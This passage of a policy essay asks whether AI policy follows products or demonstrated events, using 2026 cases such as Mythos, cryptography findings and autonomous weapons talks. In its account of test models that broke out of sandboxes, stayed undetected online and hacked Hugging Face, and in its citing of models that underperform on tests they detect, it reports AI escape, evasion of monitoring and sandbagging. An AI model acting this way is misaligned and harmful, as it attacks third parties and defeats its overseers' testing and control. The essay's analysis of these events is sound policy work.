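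Other officials moved faster. According to press reports cited in the letter, the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had warned bank executives about Mythos by April 10, three days after the announcement. Japan had set up a financial task force by April 24, and by the end of the month the White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public only in June, so public use can't explain any of these responses.

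News coverage remains a possible cause, because the announcement was a major story. There had also been real incidents. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos through a contractor. Several months earlier, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) had written to Cairncross because Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Anthropic's AI, a deployed product, to attack 30 organisations, including government agencies. The letter about Mythos, which had not been used in an attack, had many more signatures, although a letter's sponsors may choose how many signatures to seek.

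In another letter, which Senate Democrats published, a senator asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan on AI-enabled hacking by July 1. The White House had been considering executive action, but Axios reported that disagreement over how strict to be had delayed it. In June President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. His administration had spent the previous winter trying to stop states from regulating AI.

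LaCasse reports that by September the White House had shared an outline of the review with a few companies but had not published the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and a nonprofit went to court. A writer for Lawfare also questioned whether Cairncross's office was directing the response to Mythos, so the members of Congress may have sent their requests to an office with less influence than its title suggests.

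### Test models that hacked other organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI had meant to test its model without internet access. The model found a previously unknown security flaw, reportedly spent days on the internet undetected, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported three incidents, which it had failed to detect for months.

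*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes letters that House Democrats sent to the two companies on August 10. The OpenAI letter had 29 signatures and the Anthropic letter had 22. The members asked how the models had escaped and how the companies had monitored them. Stanciuc also mentions a Reuters report that monitoring had been switched off during earlier OpenAI tests.

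On the same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. All 19 signatories were Democrats. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and wanted Congress to act before something much worse happened. They then turned to unemployment, which had no connection to the hacks. We would expect this from Leicht's account of AI politics, since politicians can use a dramatic event to promote concerns they already have.

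These incidents had victims, so the response did not strictly come before harm. It is still evidence against the claim that policy attention follows deployed products, because the behaviour occurred in tests, not in a service the companies sold. It is also evidence that an incident can prompt a response that warnings had not. Experts had discussed escaping AI for years, and members of Congress had heard about tests of misbehaving models in June 2025.

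By September the interest had spread to both parties. LaCasse reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was planning a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and had sent the company 16 questions. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. According to people with knowledge of the talks, the three senators were responding mainly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that a race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

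Coxon's resignation is difficult to classify. It was a sudden, public event, but his message was a forecast, and the resignation demonstrated nothing new about what an AI system could do. If senators responded to it, they were responding to expert opinion that had become news. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements that week, so it is hard to know how much influence the resignation had.

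The incidents also show a weakness in the earlier state laws. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to produce it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So it is unclear whether a company would have to report a hack like the one on Hugging Face. Legislators foresaw the general problem but set the reporting threshold for much larger disasters.

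### The cryptography findings

The strongest evidence against both the product claim and the news claim is a case involving the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was advancing much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

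These conversations began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. No public product used the findings, and nobody had been harmed. The press had not reported the matter, so news coverage of it can't have prompted the officials to act. It is harder to separate these causes in most other AI cases.

The public response came on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the new concern to discoveries disclosed by leading AI companies. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a joint government statement that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies supported the faster transition.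 *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the weaknesses on December 5, after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets.

The NSA was unusually well placed to respond. It already employed people who understood the problem, and the replacement codes existed. The government had started looking for them in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, although no known quantum computer could break the old codes. In that earlier programme, officials were also acting on a projected risk. Mathematicians had known since 1994 how a large enough quantum computer would break common codes, so the forecast was far more precise than most warnings about AI.

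VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime". He does not name his sources or the models, so the extent of the practice is uncertain. If he is right, counts of hearings, bills and published documents leave out some of the government's most consequential attention to AI. Because that attention goes to unreleased models, the counts would make policy look more focused on products than it is.

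### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one, drew policy attention early, but years of attention have not produced a rule. In 2013 a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, called on countries to suspend work on them. That November the members of a treaty on inhumane weapons agreed to begin talks. A few systems, such as naval guns that shoot down missiles automatically and drones that seek out radar, already had some of these abilities. But the talks were mainly about weapons that experts expected to come later.

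The products then arrived during the diplomatic talks. In 2021 UN investigators reported that drones able to attack without an operator's control may have pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The war in Ukraine led both sides to add more automation to their drones. Governments didn't agree to start drafting international rules until November 2026. The drafters have two years, and governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding.

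Neither expert concern nor use explains this timing well. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, and Russia and the United States have both resisted binding rules. This is an extreme form of the friction that Jones and colleagues describe. Anticipatory rules are still possible under consensus. In 1995 the members banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used them widely in war. That ban was easier to agree on because few armed forces thought they needed such lasers, whereas several now depend on increasingly autonomous drones.

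### Products or demonstrated events?

These cases support a different claim, that policy attention follows demonstrated events. A demonstrated event can be either a publicised harm or a specific result that shows what an AI system can do. The term must exclude ordinary product launches and general forecasts, or almost anything would count.

| Case | Was the AI system in public use? | Had the harm occurred? | Was there a demonstrated event? |
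|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal of 2021 | Mostly | Often | Yes, several failures of software |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Yes | No | Not clearly, apart from ChatGPT |
| State frontier-model laws | Yes | No | Test results, but no single event |
| Responses to Mythos | No | No known attack | Yes |
| Responses to escaped test models | No | Yes, hacks | Yes |
| Requests about cryptography | No | No | Yes, known only to insiders |
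| Start of UN weapons talks | Hardly | No | No |

Demonstrated events explain the federal responses of 2026 better than products do, and they also fit the timing of the chatbot and deepfake laws. Products still matter, because people have to be using a chatbot before it can harm them. But a product doesn't appear to be necessary to get officials' attention, and it often isn't enough.

The claim that policy follows events is wrong about the start of the UN talks and only weakly explains the state frontier-model laws. In both cases, experts persuaded officials to take up a danger that nobody had yet experienced. The results were limited to a long discussion at the UN and a set of reporting duties in the states. Expert warnings may be able to put a risk on the agenda even when they don't overcome much of the opposition to strict rules.

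Events don't explain the strength of the response either. The Mythos and Hugging Face letters required little of their signatories, and a voluntary review is much weaker than a licence. The NSA's request to pause research was more demanding, but VandeHei does not establish that every company complied. The 2026 cases would be much less impressive if attention were measured by binding federal law.

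In all three 2026 cases, officials also depended heavily on companies to tell them what had happened. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, the developers disclosed their models' escapes, and researchers at the companies reported the cryptographic results. If a company had stayed silent, officials might have responded later or not at all. This gives developers some control over which capabilities officials respond to, and reporting laws such as SB 53 only partly reduce that control.

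Selection is a problem here too, as with the drug disasters, because an alarming test result that everyone ignored would be much harder to find. To measure how often capabilities attract attention, researchers would need a list of serious test results compiled by someone who didn't know which ones officials later took up.

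## Is it a mistake for policy to follow products?

If legislators do respond mostly to products in use and to publicised events, whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm waiting would do, which varies by risk. Courts can compensate a job applicant whom biased software rejected, but nobody can undo an epidemic that someone started with AI's help.

### The case for waiting

Laws are easier to write for harms that have already happened. Parents' lawsuits against chatbot companies, for instance, showed legislators which features to regulate. Legislators trying to prevent a catastrophe have fewer details to work with, which may be why New York's governor found the RAISE Act too vague. Past harms also give regulators a baseline. If chatbot laws work, similar cases should become rarer.

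Forecasts offer less guidance. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes two sound ways to estimate a probability: counting similar past events, as car insurers do, and using a precise model, as poker players can. Neither works for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047.

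"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will develop like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. If AI's effects arrive this slowly, legislators will have time to see the harms and respond. Acting sooner could write the wrong categories into law. For example, a rule that treats all insurance software as high-risk would cover both a program that decides claims and one that only reads scanned forms.

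This argument's weakest part is its assumption that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The models that hacked other organisations in 2026 were still being tested, and Mythos alarmed officials when it had few users. Slow adoption gives legislators time to deal with job losses, but it offers little protection against harms that a single malicious user or escaped model could cause.

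Narayanan and Kapoor, however, want governments to prepare rather than simply wait. They accept that attackers might suddenly gain new abilities, and they recommend a approach they call resilience, which includes early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures would help whether or not the worst forecasts are right. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later clarification, argues that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee.

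They also believe that if AI is a normal technology, inequality and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophes do. Federal AI documents barely cover concentrated power, so this argument doesn't justify how American officials have divided their attention.

### The case for acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Society can steer a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" because other technologies, businesses and habits have come to depend on the technology.

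Genus and Stirling (2018) write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often cite the dilemma without Collingridge's advice for dealing with it. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so he was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. Large data centers have all of these features, and AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them. A legislature that waits ten years may find that many jobs and local budgets depend on the industry. The growth of AI companies' political spending since 2023 suggests that it will also face more lobbying. Collingridge also thought that competition between companies or countries made it harder to change course, which fits the way members of Congress have used rivalry with China to argue against regulation.

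Some AI decisions can't be reversed once made. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A law passed after a harmful release could prevent another but couldn't undo the first.

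Legislation is also slow. Bengio and colleagues write that the best models improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. California took 19 months to go from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53, a fairly modest transparency law.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition (2025) warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk later. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. One of its examples is computing thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. The EU and California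 both measure the computing used to train a model, but developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, so a threshold based on training could miss some dangerous systems.

The danger of waiting depends largely on whether small accidents come before large ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm would be severe, even though early precautions are more likely to backfire. But it argues that AI capabilities don't usually jump when developers increase their inputs steadily, so it defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. If this is right, legislators who respond to events will usually get a warning before a disaster.

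The attack on Hugging Face was arguably such a warning, because it revealed a serious problem without killing anyone. But a warning helps only if somebody notices it, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to detect their models' escapes.

### Comparing the expected costs

A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose a legislature can adopt a rule now or wait to see whether a harm occurs. Let $p$ be the probability that the harm will occur without the rule, $U$ the damage that a late rule could neither prevent nor repair, and $K$ the cost of the rule, including the useful products it discourages. If an early rule prevents all the damage, the expected costs are

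$$\text{act now} = K, \qquad \text{wait} = p\,(U + K)$$

The legislature always pays for the rule if it acts now. If it waits, it pays only if the harm occurs, but then it also suffers the damage. Acting now is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{K}{K + U}$$

All the numbers in the table are invented, with costs in billions of dollars.

| Case | $p$ | $U$ | $K$ | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Act now if $p$ is above |
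|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repairable harm | 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Irreversible harm | 10% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Irreversible but less likely | 5% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 9% |
| Irreversible, with a costlier rule | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Unlikely catastrophe | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.1% |

The first two cases differ only in how much of the damage a late rule could prevent or repair, and that changes the answer. In the next two, a lower probability or a more expensive rule makes waiting the better choice again. The catastrophe is only a tenth as likely as the harm in the second case, but it still easily justifies acting early.

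The model leaves out several things that matter. If an early rule prevented only half the damage in the second case, acting now would cost $1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$, so waiting would cost less. But the industry's growth might triple the cost of a late rule, as Collingridge would expect, and waiting would then cost $0.1 \times (10 + 3) = 1.3$.

It also matters whether the legislature can reverse the rule. Suppose it can repeal an unnecessary rule after paying only a quarter of the cost. The expected cost of acting now falls to

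$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.325$$

That is almost as low as the loss from waiting in the first case, where the harm is mostly repairable, and far lower than the loss from waiting in the second. This supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and is a good argument for early rules that expire unless the legislature renews them. But such rules work only if legislators let the bad ones expire.

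Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy because nobody knows the probabilities, or even whether some restrictions would raise or lower the risk. We can still use the formula to work out what someone who would wait in the last case must believe, which is that the catastrophe has less than about one chance in 1,000 or that the rule wouldn't work. Believing that takes a lot of confidence when experts disagree so widely. But the formula is also easy to abuse. A large enough $U$ will justify almost any rule against almost any imagined disaster, so legislators also need some evidence that the disaster is possible and that the rule would help.

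### Does attention to one AI risk come at the expense of another?

Critics have often said that warnings of human extinction distract the public from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though its committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

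*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea on the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

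People were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simple claim that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

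The result may not apply to a legislature. A survey participant can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a committee that spends an afternoon on biological weapons can't spend the same afternoon on chatbots. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of lobbying and hiring, which influence whom a committee consults. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The most relevant distraction here would be the opposite one, in which products take legislators' time away from projected risks.

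Even in a legislature, attention to one AI risk need not come at the expense of another, because the time could come from other subjects, such as highways or taxes. There is some evidence that growing interest in AI can help several problems at once. In 2026, Illinois passed its frontier-model law during the wave of chatbot bills, and California enacted its second companion chatbot law and its two laws on independent checks in the same month. The June 2025 hearing on China included questions about both deepfakes and superintelligence.

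Attention to deployed products doesn't help address every projected risk, since officials still neglect power concentration. We also don't know how many frontier-model bills states would have passed if legislators had spent less time on chatbots. A better test would be to follow individual committees with a fixed number of hearing days and see what they dropped when they added a chatbot hearing.

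### Campaigning on present harms

If the public cares most about present harms, campaigners could use that concern to win rules that also reduce future harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, so they have an interest in campaigning.

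One study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each asking for the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages. This method forces people to choose between worries, so it is a little more like setting priorities in a legislature with limited time than a survey that asks about each worry separately. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. But saying that a message would make you act is much easier than acting. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

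Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbot-related suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into a single agenda.

But legislators can satisfy the public with much less. A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, for example, does nothing to prevent a biological attack. Leicht would add that politicians will attach public anger to whatever cause they already support. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns may stop at shallow measures or provoke the industry to fight back. They answer that campaigners must treat each early success as a step towards wider rules.

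There is little evidence so far that this works. Legislators in four states added child protection to frontier-model bills, so the two causes can be combined. But the campaign against companion chatbots contributed little to the frontier-model laws that states have enacted. Drawing attention to concrete harms seems effective at getting AI onto the agenda but unreliable for securing any particular safeguard.

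### Rules triggered by measured capability

Policymakers could also decide now what will happen if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Companies already make such "if-then" commitments. For example, a developer promises to add security and monitoring if a test shows that its model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which rely on such promises. A law could turn these promises into legal duties. This would suit officials who respond to demonstrated capabilities anyway, and it wouldn't burden the developers of models that turn out to be harmless.

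Such a rule depends on how accurate the test is. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse on tests than they could have. Companies also set different thresholds and usually don't say how much risk they would accept.

The irreversible case in the table shows how much this matters. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If we ignore the cost of testing, the expected cost of a triggered rule is

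$$0.1 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 11) + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.39$$

That is a much smaller loss than from acting now (1) or waiting (1.1), so even an imperfect test can be worth using. But if the test misses 90% of dangerous models, the loss rises to 1.09, barely better than waiting.

One remedy is to treat an unclear result as a reason for caution. Several developers did this in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. The rule then misses fewer dangerous models but restricts more safe ones. Lawmakers could also require outside testers and use serious incidents as a second trigger. None of this helps with risks that have no test. A legislature that relied only on measured capability would still neglect power concentration, because a company's influence depends on much more than what its model can do.

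### Standing bodies that look ahead

A permanent body can study a risk for years without needing a scandal to justify the work. The safety report is one attempt at this, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is another. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first findings, released days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. They cover seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

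The most obvious objection is that officials can ignore the reports. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on new technologies, then closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. Forecasts alone may also fail to hold officials' attention. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) opens with what AI agents had already done in recent months, although Bengio had warned about advanced AI for years.

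Reports can go out of date quickly, too. The 2026 safety report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include Mythos or the escaped test models. A panel can also make one group's mistake official. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A panel of AI experts who all know each other could make a similar mistake, especially if companies control much of the evidence.

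These are good reasons to include people who disagree and to publish more often, but neither would force a legislature to listen, and a legal duty to reply would go further. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set up an independent committee that reports on progress every year, and it requires the government to respond to each report before Parliament. Ministers can still reject the advice, but they have to do so in public. A similar duty for AI could put power concentration on the agenda every year, even without a product, a victim or an alarming test result to prompt it.
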